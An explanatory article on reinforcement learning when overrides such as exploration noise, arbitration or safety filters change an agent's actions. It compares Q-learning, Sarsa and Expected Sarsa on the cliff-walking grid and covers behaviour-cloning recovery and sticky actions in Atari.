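# When the actions an agent executes differ from those its policy selects

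## Selected actions, executed actions and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard account assumes that every action the agent selects takes effect. In working systems this is often untrue because of overrides, in which another process replaces or alters the action before it reaches the motors.

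A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement. Several times a second its controller, a neural network, selects one of four commands: left, straight, right or stop. Suppose it selects straight. If the robot is still in training, it may replace that command with a random one, such as right, to learn where other commands lead. The robot may also run a second behaviour that keeps it away from pedestrians, and the procedure that chooses between the two may choose the second behaviour's command, left. Or an emergency brake may detect a child ahead and stop the robot. In each case the controller's selected action is straight, but the executed action, the one that takes effect, is right, left or stop.

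Overrides matter to learning because they change the expected reward of a choice. The shortest route to a door may run along the edge of a kerb, which is fine if the robot's commands always take effect but risky if it sometimes swerves at random. A policy is fragile if its expected reward falls steeply when something overrides a small share of its actions. Whether a learner comes to prefer the kerb depends on whether its method assumes that its own selections will take effect from now on or that the overrides will continue. In the two best-known learning rules, a single term determines which assumption is made.

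### The decision process and its values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state s is a description of the situation, complete enough to predict what can happen next. The robot's state would include its position, its speed and the positions of nearby pedestrians. When action a takes effect in state s, the environment gives a reward R(s,a), a single number, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

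The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of selecting each action a in each state s. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

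Most of the methods discussed below work through action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return of executing a in state s and then following some stated policy. The policy has to be stated, because "straight" near the kerb has one value if a steady driver takes over afterwards and another if an erratic one does. For a policy π, the values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

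$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The value of an action is the expected sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of what the policy does next.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

A learner does not usually know the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve that equation directly. It keeps a running estimate of each action value instead. After each step it moves the estimate a little way, set by a step size α, towards an update target that it computes from the reward it has just received and its own estimates for the next state. Two classic rules do this as follows:

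$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

They differ in one term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent does take next. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.)

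An invented example shows the size of the difference. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, and γ is 0.9. In the next state, beside the kerb, its current estimates are 10 for straight, 8 for left, 6 for stop and −20 for right, which would take it over the edge. The Q-learning target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, whichever command the robot executes next. The Sarsa target is also 8 if the robot next goes straight, but −19 if a random move sends it right. If the robot goes straight except on one step in ten, when it draws evenly from the four commands, the Sarsa target averages 7.19. Sarsa's estimates are therefore slightly lower at every step beside the kerb, and over a long stretch the reductions can add up enough to change the robot's route.

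On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that generates the agent's behaviour, including its exploration. Sarsa is the standard example. Off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from behaviour generated by another. For example, Q-learning learns the value of always choosing the best action while the agent is still making random moves.

### Notation for overrides

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always executes the action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added one component to the MDP, an override function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They called the resulting model a modified-action MDP and used it to prove which learning rules take account of overrides and which ignore them.

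The override function turns the selected policy π into an executed policy, for which the symbol is π with a dot:

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

Without overrides, the two policies are equal. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and π̇ the empirical policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "executed policy" for the policy that results from applying a safety filter. This plainer name also suits the other overrides.

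Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest case. With probability ε the learner ignores the selected action and draws one evenly from the whole action set 𝒜; otherwise the selected action goes through:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

If ε is 0.1 and the robot's policy always selects "straight", the wheels receive "straight" 92.5 percent of the time and each of the other three commands 2.5 percent of the time. Only 7.5 percent of actions change because a quarter of the random draws also pick "straight". Many textbooks count the random draws as part of the policy, so the executed action is always the one the policy selected. The robot behaves the same under either description, but keeping the noise separate lets us ask what π would do once the noise stops.

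A safety monitor works differently. Let C(s) be the set of actions it permits in state s. One simple monitor removes the forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again sum to one:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in C(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} & \text{if } a \in C(s) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Langlois and Everitt use this as their first example, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula for what it calls action masking with a finite list of actions. Suppose the robot's policy gives straight a probability of 0.5, left 0.3, right 0.1 and stop 0.1, and the monitor forbids straight and right. The permitted actions have a total probability of 0.4, so dividing by 0.4 raises left to 0.75 and stop to 0.25. The formula is undefined if the policy puts all its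 probability on forbidden actions, because the denominator is then zero. A designer has to supply a fallback for that case, such as braking.

Sarsa is ambiguous in this notation, because its a′ could be an action drawn from π or the action the agent executes under π̇. The two are equivalent in an ordinary MDP, but under overrides they give two versions of Sarsa, which can learn different policies from the same experience.

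### Who overrides, how, and when

The robot's three overrides differ in their cause, in how predictable they are and in when they occur.

| Override | Who causes it | Random or systematic | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | The learning algorithm | Random | Normally in training only |
| Arbitration | Another behaviour of the same agent, through the procedure that combines them | Mostly systematic | Wherever the behaviours run together, usually in training and deployment |
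| Safety monitor | A separate component, or a human supervisor | Systematic | In training, in deployment or in both |

An override is systematic if it tends to go the same way whenever the same situation comes up. A learner that takes account of overrides can exploit this regularity. For example, if the brake always fires in front of the school, the robot can take another street. Epsilon-greedy noise is equally likely in every street, so a learner can only avoid places where a random move would be harmful. When arbitration combines two behaviours with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the compromise can be an action that neither behaviour chose.

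Timing matters most for monitors, because engineers use them during training, at run time, or both. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but is absent afterwards, and they warn that the policy should not learn to rely on that help. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that trains without a monitor and gets one only at run time. This arrangement is simple to set up, but the policy may never learn to be safe by itself. The robotics paper *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps each policy's filter the same in training and deployment, so that the policy experiences the consequences of being corrected while it can still adapt to them.

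Monitors belong to the wider field of safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts the field's methods into those that change what the learner maximises and those that change how it explores. A monitor that blocks commands during training changes how the learner explores, but it can leave the reward function unchanged. We therefore can't predict much about what the agent will come to prefer unless we also know the learning rule.

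Hardware can also change an agent's actions. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as reasons why a robot may not carry out the action its policy generated. The notation covers a worn steering motor as well as a brake. Researchers often study such faults by assuming a hypothetical adversary that alters actions to reduce the return as much as possible. This assumption is much harsher than random noise, and a policy designed for it may earn less reward under ordinary wear than it otherwise would.

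### Sensor error, changed environments and the boundary of the environment

Disturbances can also cause a robot to err without any override. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than sixty test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, distinguishes disturbances that corrupt the agent's observations, alter its actions before execution, or change the environment. Each type may be random or adversarial.

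Suppose low sun makes a clear pavement look blocked, and the robot selects left. The wheels receive "left", so the selected and executed actions agree. The fault is in the state given to the policy. Now suppose the robot perceives the pavement correctly and selects straight, and the wheels receive "straight", but the robot slides on wet leaves. The leaves have changed the transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a). With an override, the robot perceives the pavement correctly and the transition probabilities are unchanged, but the action that enters P(s′ | s,a) is not the one the policy selected.

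The line between an override and an environment is partly a matter of bookkeeping, however. Gu and colleagues themselves list human intervention, along with wind and friction, among the disturbances of the environment. An override that depends only on the state and the selected action can always move across the line. Let φ(s,a) be the action that a filter executes when the agent selects a in state s. Oh and colleagues define a new MDP with these transitions and rewards:

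$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

In this filtered MDP, the filter is part of the environment, like friction, so every selected action counts as taking effect. If the filter chooses its replacement at random, the transition probabilities are averages over the possible replacements, as Krasowski and colleagues work out in detail. Epsilon-greedy noise can be treated as part of the environment in the same way.

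Treating the filter as part of the environment or part of the agent changes what the learner records, but not how the robot moves. If the learner stores the selected action, it learns that selecting "straight" with a child ahead leads to a standstill, and even Q-learning's estimates of future value then include the effect of the brake. If it stores the executed action, the standstill is recorded under "stop". The value of "straight" then depends on theTIMES the robot did go straight, and Q-learning estimates future value as if the filter will not brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends storing the executed action, since otherwise the learner credits outcomes to actions that never happened. That is right if the values are meant to describe the actions themselves. Oh and colleagues can safely store the selected action because their filter stays in place after training, whereas without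 it, selecting "straight" with a child ahead would no longer lead to a standstill.

Some overrides cannot be redescribed as part of the environment. The renormalising monitor is a borderline case, because its output depends on all the probabilities that π assigns in the current state, so a redescription has to treat that whole distribution as the agent's action. Langlois and Everitt also consider a supervisor who inspects the hidden activations of the policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. They point out that an override has no equivalent as a state transition if it can depend on the policy in arbitrary ways, beyond the policy's choice in the present state. For example, two robots could stand at the same spot and select the same command, and such a supervisor might stop only one of them because of what that robot's network would do on some other street.

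## Why a good policy can fail when a few actions change

After an override, the policy must continue from whatever state the executed action leads to. The performance difference lemma gives the exact amount of reward the policy loses because of overrides.

### An exact measure of fragility

The lemma uses the state value V_π(s), which is the expected return from starting in state s and following π from then on. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for any two policies. Here one is the selected policy π and the other is the executed policy π̇:

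$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\dot\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\dot\pi}}\Big[\,V_\pi(s) - \sum_a \dot\pi(a \mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

The left side is the return the agent loses to overrides when it starts in s₀. On the right, d_π̇ is the share of time the agent spends in each state while overrides are active, with later steps discounted. The bracket is the expected loss when one step is exposed to overrides and every later selection takes effect. The factor 1/(1−γ) acts as a number of steps and equals 100 when γ is 0.99.

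To see why, suppose the overrides act for the first t steps and then stop. With t = 0 the expected return is V_π, and as t grows it approaches the return under permanent overrides. Letting the overrides act for one more step lowers the expected return by γᵗ times the bracket, averaged over the states the agent has reached by then. Adding up these reductions for every t gives the whole difference.

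The formula gives the correct loss for overrides that never stop, even though its action values are calculated as if overrides stop after the current step. This works because the formula averages over the states the agent visits while the overrides continue. A learner therefore needs both Q_π and information about which states the overrides will lead to. Swapping the two policies gives an equally exact version, in which the action values are calculated as if overrides continue and the average is over the states the agent visits without overrides.

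If a random action b replaces the selected action with probability ε, the bracket is ε times the average of V_π(s) − Q_π(s,b), the return lost to one override. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1 percent, the total loss equals the average loss from a single override. For example, a policy that earns 1 point per step has a discounted return of 100. If each override lowers the return by 1 point, the total discounted loss is 1 point. If the policy earns nothing after the first override, the loss is about 50 points.

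That cost has two parts. Write V\* and Q\* for the values under the best possible policy, and suppose π itself does as well as possible from s. Then

$$V_\pi(s) - Q_\pi(s,b) = \underbrace{V_*(s) - Q_*(s,b)}_{\text{unavoidable cost}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_*(s') - V_\pi(s')\big]}_{\text{recovery cost}}$$

The unavoidable loss is the return lost by taking the wrong action, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The recovery loss is how much worse π does from the next state s′ than the best policy would. A policy can have a perfect record on its usual route and still have a very large recovery loss, because the record contains no evidence about states off that route. Kakade and Langford describe a related mismatch in policy improvement, in which a policy can look nearly optimal in the states it usually visits even though it could improve greatly in states it rarely reaches.

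### The cliff-walking grid

In cliff walking, a small test problem for learning rules, nearly all the damage is unavoidable cost. The version in Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, part of a widely used software library, has 4 rows and 12 columns:

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
S C C C C C C C C C C G
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach G, moving up, right, down or left. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into a cliff cell, C, gives −100 and puts the agent back at S. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum. For tasks like this, *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states and proves a version of the lemma for episodes of limited length. In this version, the losses of the individual steps add up.

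The shortest route goes up one row, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down to the goal. It takes 13 steps and passes through the ten cells directly above the cliff. A route along the top row takes 17 steps. If every selected action takes effect, the edge route is better by 4 points.

Now let a random move replace the selected one on 10 percent of steps, with all four directions equally likely. On each step the chance of a downward slip is 0.1/4 = 0.025. The agent gets past the ten cells without a slip with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so the expected number of falls before a success is

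$$(1-0.025)^{-10} - 1 \approx 0.29$$

If each fall loses 100 points, the edge route loses about 29 points to save 4 steps. When 1 percent of moves are random, the expected loss from falls is only 2.5 points, and the edge route is still better. The two routes break even when about 1.5 percent of moves are random.

This simplified calculation counts only downward slips from those ten cells. Random moves also waste steps on both routes, and a random move to the right from the start cell leads into the cliff on either route. Neither effect is nearly large enough to close the 25-point gap.

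The lemma shows where the 29 points come from. In a cell above the cliff, the edge policy loses 2 points when a random move takes the agent up or left, because it has to make up the lost ground. It loses between 102 and 111 points when the move is down, depending on how close the agent was to the goal. On the top row, no wrong move loses more than 2 points if the policy responds sensibly. Overrides happen equally often on the two routes, but an override on the edge can lose fifty times as many points. Under these random moves, Q-learning learns the edge route and Sarsa learns a longer, safer one.

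The kind of override matters as much as its frequency. If an adversary took over on 10 percent of steps and always moved the agent down, the same calculation would give about 1.9 falls per success. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) describes how to guard against this sort of attack. Gymnasium also offers a slippery version of the grid. In that version, each move goes in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions with equal probability, according to the documentation for another implementation, EnvPool's *Toy Text*. When the agent is beside the cliff, selecting "right" therefore leads to a fall one time in three. Selecting "up" never does, so the agent can move away from the edge safely.

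### Policies that never learned to recover

The top row is safe only for a policy that chooses each move based on the agent's current position. Suppose the agent follows a memorised list of moves: up three times, right eleven times, down three times. If a random move in another direction replaces any of the eleven moves to the right, the agent ends up at least one column short and then walks down into the cliff. When 10 percent of moves are random, the chance of at least one such replacement is 58 percent. The agent loses 100 points for this mistake if it follows the list, but at most 2 if its policy takes position into account, and the entire difference comes from how well it can recover afterwards.

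Real policies can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a network to recorded pairs of situations and expert actions. A good expert seldom gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. When the trained policy makes a small error, it ends up in situations slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to err again.

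Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, with a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.01 on each step while it is still on the expert's path and, in the worst case, is wrong on every step after its first error. It makes about 0.5 wrong moves on average in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, because a longer task gives more opportunities for a first error and leaves more steps after it. If the policy could return to the path within a few steps, the number of wrong moves would grow only in proportion to the task's length.

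Like that first error, an override puts the cloned policy in an unfamiliar situation, even if the policy would never have made the mistake.

In the worst case, errors grow faster in continuous control, where the physical system can also amplify small deviations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small copying error can grow as 2ᴴ over a task of H steps. How often this happens in practice is less clear. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the losses of behaviour cloning rose strongly with task length, but it contrasts this with earlier work on similar tasks that found little such effect. In the earlier experiments, the network could represent the expert's policy exactly. The paper suggests that errors compound mainly because the network cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than because there are too few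 demonstrations.

### Teaching recovery by disturbing the expert

The direct remedy is to collect data on recovery. DAgger, a method from 2011, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what the policy should have done in the situations it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. DAgger requires keeping an expert available throughout and letting an unfinished policy control the robot.

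In 2017 Laskey and colleagues proposed DART, which adds noise to an expert's actions while the expert demonstrates the task. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include recoveries. DART shapes the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors. The expert controls the robot throughout, but DART still needs repeated rounds of data collection to adjust the noise.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed a simpler scheme with fixed noise and a single round of collection. The expert selects an action u, the machine executes u plus noise, and the dataset stores u:

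$$u_t = \pi^{*}(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; u_t + \sigma z_t)$$

Here π\* is the expert's policy, x is the state of the machine, f describes how it moves, z is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. This override is deliberate and happens during training. The selected action is the correct label because it is the expert's response to the disturbed state. Storing the executed action as the label instead would teach the policy to imitate the noise.

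Zhang and colleagues proved that this data can prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided the machine's movements and the expert's actions vary smoothly and the expert can recover from small disturbances. They also cite a proof that, for machines that are unstable without feedback, no algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The data must still include some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise shifts the path the expert follows, and a policy trained only on shifted paths can keep an error that depends on the noise level σ, however well it fits the data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, sufficiently large fixed noise worked about as well as the iterative methods DAgger and DART. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than fixed noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs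 by DAgger's learned policy and to DART shaping the noise too aggressively.

*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a way to train policies to recover from disturbances without new demonstrations. The policies predict the next 20 actions at once. During training, the method slightly alters the robot's recorded joint positions, as if something had pushed the arm, and requires only the last 10 predicted actions to match the demonstration. The policy can use the first 10 to recover from the push in its own way. Ordinary noise augmentation also alters the recorded positions, but it requires all 20 actions to match the demonstration, so it trains the policy to ignore the push.

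Park and Lee tested the method on 51 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 100 demonstrations per task and six types of policy. Average success rose for all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points. A transformer policy's success rate rose from 57.4 to 67.7 percent, compared with 59.3 percent with ordinary noise augmentation. They also started policies from positions off the demonstrated path and measured where the predicted actions led. With the new training, four of the six finished closer to the demonstrations than they had started. The other two, both based on diffusion models, still moved away, but by less than without it.

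The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Park and Lee report the best setting for each task and each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so chance alone can shift it by about 7 points. The deviations in the tests also come from the policies' own errors, not from external overrides. The tests are therefore good evidence that policies can learn to recover without new data, but only indirect evidence about what happens when something else moves the arm.

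Predicting several actions at once, known as action chunking, can make a policy less sensitive to its own errors but slower to correct for changes someone else makes to its actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* finds that executing chunks reduces the compounding of a policy's errors, and that acting on a delayed observation reduces it by exactly as much. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar benefit for machines in which the effects of a disturbance die away without feedback, such as an arm whose low-level controller holds it to a commanded position. But a robot does not observe its surroundings partway through a chunk. In Park and Lee's tests, the robot executes all 20 actions before it observes anything again, so an override on the second action would go uncorrected for 18 more.

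### Memorised action sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test learning algorithms, originally allowed the same kind of memorisation as the cliff grid. Its games were deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same result. An agent could score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it without looking at the screen.

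*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of actions and screens it has encountered in a tree, follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

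To expose this kind of memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the one it executed on the previous frame. This is a mild override. Agents usually choose an action once every four or five frames, and with four frames per choice the old action persists through all of them only once in 256 times. Machado and colleagues let three algorithms learn for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, and compared their average scores over the last 100 games:

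| Game | Brute, without → with | Sarsa, without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

DQN is a form of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network, and the Sarsa agent used hand-designed features of the screen. In Asterix and Space Invaders the Brute had the highest score of the three without sticky actions and the lowest with them. DQN and Sarsa, which choose actions from what is on the screen, lost at most a fifth of their scores.

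These results measure how well each algorithm learns when its actions are unreliable, since the sticky actions were present throughout training. The Brute fails partly because the same history almost never occurs twice, so its tree is of little use. A different experiment comes closer to showing what overrides do to a policy that has already been learned. Machado and colleagues reproduce 2015 results by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of one agent on 61 games. The version that had memorised its moves did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. The version trained with random disturbances held up better, but scored lower when the game was deterministic.

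Machado and colleagues also considered replacing the agent's action with a uniformly random one, as on the cliff grid. They preferred sticky actions because a random move can be disastrous in places like the narrow pyramid in the game Q\*bert, where one wrong jump loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can prepare by switching to "do nothing" before it lands near the edge. On the cliff grid, an agent on the edge route selects right again and again, so a repeated action is also a move to the right. If it turns down only after reaching the last column, sticky actions will never make it fall off the cliff, even at a rate of 25 percent. Uniform random moves make the edge route the worse choice at a rate of only 2.5 percent. A good score with sticky actions therefore does not establish that a policy will tolerate another kind of override.

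Memorised sequences can still be a useful starting point. Go-Explore, an algorithm that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019 for games with rare rewards, first finds a solution and then makes it reliable. In the first stage, it saves copies of the game at promising points, reloads them and explores from there. This produces a high-scoring sequence of actions that may fail if even one of them changes.

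The second stage turns the sequence into a policy. The agent starts near the end of the recorded sequence, in a version of the game with random disturbances, and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording did from that point. It then starts a little earlier and repeats the process until it can play from the beginning. By then it has practised from many situations just off the recorded path, so it loses less when a changed action takes it there. This stage requires much more training and a simulator that can restart from any chosen point, which is seldom possible with a physical robot.

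Benchmarks differ in how much they test a policy's ability to cope with changed actions. Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into the Arcade Learning Environment and recommended them for both training and evaluation. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores but left the ranking of algorithms unchanged, with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still ahead of DQN. Gymnasium's cliff grid is deterministic unless the user asks for the slippery version. The Robust Gymnasium suite of Gu and colleagues goes further by including adversarial disturbances. When training and testing include the same disturbance, as with sticky actions, the score shows whether an algorithm can learn to cope with it. To find out whether a trained policy is fragile, a developer has to test it with overrides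 that were absent from its training.

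## Exploration noise and the learning rules that allow for it

Almost every reinforcement-learning agent trains with exploration noise. The noise changes the experience the agent collects and, under some learning rules, the policy it learns.

### How exploration changes the executed action

The random draws in epsilon-greedy exploration ignore everything the agent has learned, so a draw beside the kerb is as likely to send the robot over the edge as to stop it. Softmax sampling makes use of the estimates, by executing an action more often the higher its estimated value:

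$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The robot's earlier estimates beside the kerb were 10 for straight, 8 for left, 6 for stop and −20 for right. With τ = 2, it goes straight 67 percent of the time, left 24 percent and stops 9 percent, and it turns right about once in five million steps. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 turns it right on 2.5 percent of steps. But softmax protects the robot only once the estimates are roughly correct. Before the robot has ever gone over the kerb, its estimate for turning right may be as high as the others.

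When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the noise is usually Gaussian. The policy selects an angle μ(s), and the robot executes μ(s) + σz, where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. Small deviations are therefore more common than large ones.

All of these methods usually draw the noise independently at every step, so successive errors tend to cancel. Suppose each error moves the robot sideways by 1 centimetre on average (as a standard deviation) and nothing corrects it. After n independent errors, the typical displacement is σ√n, which is 10 centimetres after 100 steps. Now suppose that each error keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one, with the size of the individual errors unchanged. The displacement becomes approximately

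$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.9, an error to the left makes another error to the left likely, so the robot is typically about 41 centimetres off course after 100 steps (slightly less than the formula gives). A policy that steers the robot back towards its path reduces both figures.

The cliff grid shows the same effect with discrete moves. An agent on the top row falls only if it moves down three times in succession. If 10 percent of its moves are random and independent, the chance that three given moves are all random moves down is 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. If the random moves still make up 10 percent of the total but come in runs of three identical moves, the agent starts a run that ends in the cliff about once every 110 decisions, so the top row is no longer a safe route.

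Designers correlate noise because agents explore poorly with independent noise. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, showed that in an open grid, an epsilon-greedy agent hardly ever leaves a narrow band around its usual path, even when half its moves are exploratory. Their method repeats each random action for n steps, where the probability of n is proportional to 1/n². On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score of R2D2, a strong agent, from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level, with most of the benefit in games where rewards are hard to find. Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy where long excursions are dangerous, such as in a grid full of mines.

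Noise persists longest when it is added to the policy's parameters. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts adding noise to every action with adding it once to the parameters at the start of an episode. With parameter noise, the robot follows the same slightly altered policy until the episode ends.

### What three learning rules learn on the cliff

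Besides Q-learning and Sarsa, there is a third rule, Expected Sarsa, which replaces Sarsa's single next action with an average over the executed policy. With the step size written as η from here on, it is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[\,r + \gamma\sum_b \dot\pi(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Suppose an agent that makes 10 percent of its moves at random has just moved right along the edge of the cliff. Its estimates for the next cell are −5 for right, −7 for up and for left, and −121 for down, which loses 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. Without discounting, the Q-learning target is −1 − 5 = −6. The Expected Sarsa target is −9, because it gives each of the three other moves a weight of 0.025. Sarsa's target is −6 on most steps but −122 on one step in forty. Its average is also −9, but its standard deviation is about 18 points. Sarsa therefore needs more experience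 or a smaller step size to find the average that Expected Sarsa calculates directly.

Q-learning records falls only under "down", an action its policy never selects beside the cliff, so they don't lower its estimate for walking along the edge. Sarsa and Expected Sarsa pass the penalty for a possible fall back to each earlier move in turn, until walking along the edge has a lower estimate than taking a longer route.

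The following returns come from applying the Bellman equation to the whole grid. Unlike the simpler estimate earlier, they include wasted steps, repeated falls and slips from the start cell.

| Route | Return with 10 percent random moves | Return with no random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge (Q-learning) | about −50 | −13 |
| Along the middle row | about −21 | −15 |
| Along the top row | about −22 | −17 |

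Sarsa and Expected Sarsa favour the upper two routes. These differ by only about a point under noise, so a Sarsa agent can settle on either by chance. If the random moves stop after training, Q-learning's policy is the best of the three, and Sarsa's safer route scores 2 to 4 points less per episode. If the random moves continue, Q-learning's policy loses nearly 30 points. Q-learning also incurs this loss throughout training, even when its final policy is the right one to deploy.

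The difference depends on exploration staying at a fixed level. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, the averages in Expected Sarsa approach the maximum in Q-learning, and with enough experience both rules learn the edge route.

In *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, John (1994) pointed out that if an agent continues to explore, its best move can differ from the one that would be optimal without exploration. John proposed a form of Q-learning that takes the exploration into account.

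### The exploration-conscious criterion

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, turned this idea into a precise objective. A fixed share α of actions comes from an exploration policy π₀, and the learner looks for the policy that earns the most under that arrangement:

$$\pi_\alpha^* \in \arg\max_\pi V_{\dot\pi}, \qquad \dot\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi_0$$

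With a uniform π₀ and α = ε, this is the best policy for an epsilon-greedy agent that never stops exploring.

Shani and colleagues solve the problem by constructing a surrogate decision process, in which exploration is part of the environment. Start with the Bellman equation for the executed policy. In any state, the agent executes its own selection with probability 1−α and a draw from π₀ with probability α. Grouping the terms by the selected action a gives

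$$V_{\dot\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R_\alpha(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\alpha(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\dot\pi}(s')\Big]$$

where the rewards and transitions are weighted averages:

$$R_\alpha(s,a) = (1-\alpha)R(s,a) + \alpha\sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)R(s,b)$$

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\alpha)P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha\sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)P(s' \mid s,b)$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for π in a process with rewards R_α and transitions P_α. A policy therefore has the same value in this surrogate process without exploration as in the original process with exploration. Since the surrogate is an ordinary MDP, it has a deterministic optimal policy, which standard algorithms can find.

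The derivation works because the exploration at each step depends only on the current state. Correlated noise breaks this condition because each error also depends on the previous one. For the derivation to hold, the state would have to include the current noise value. Shani and colleagues leave the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard form of correlated Gaussian noise, to future work.

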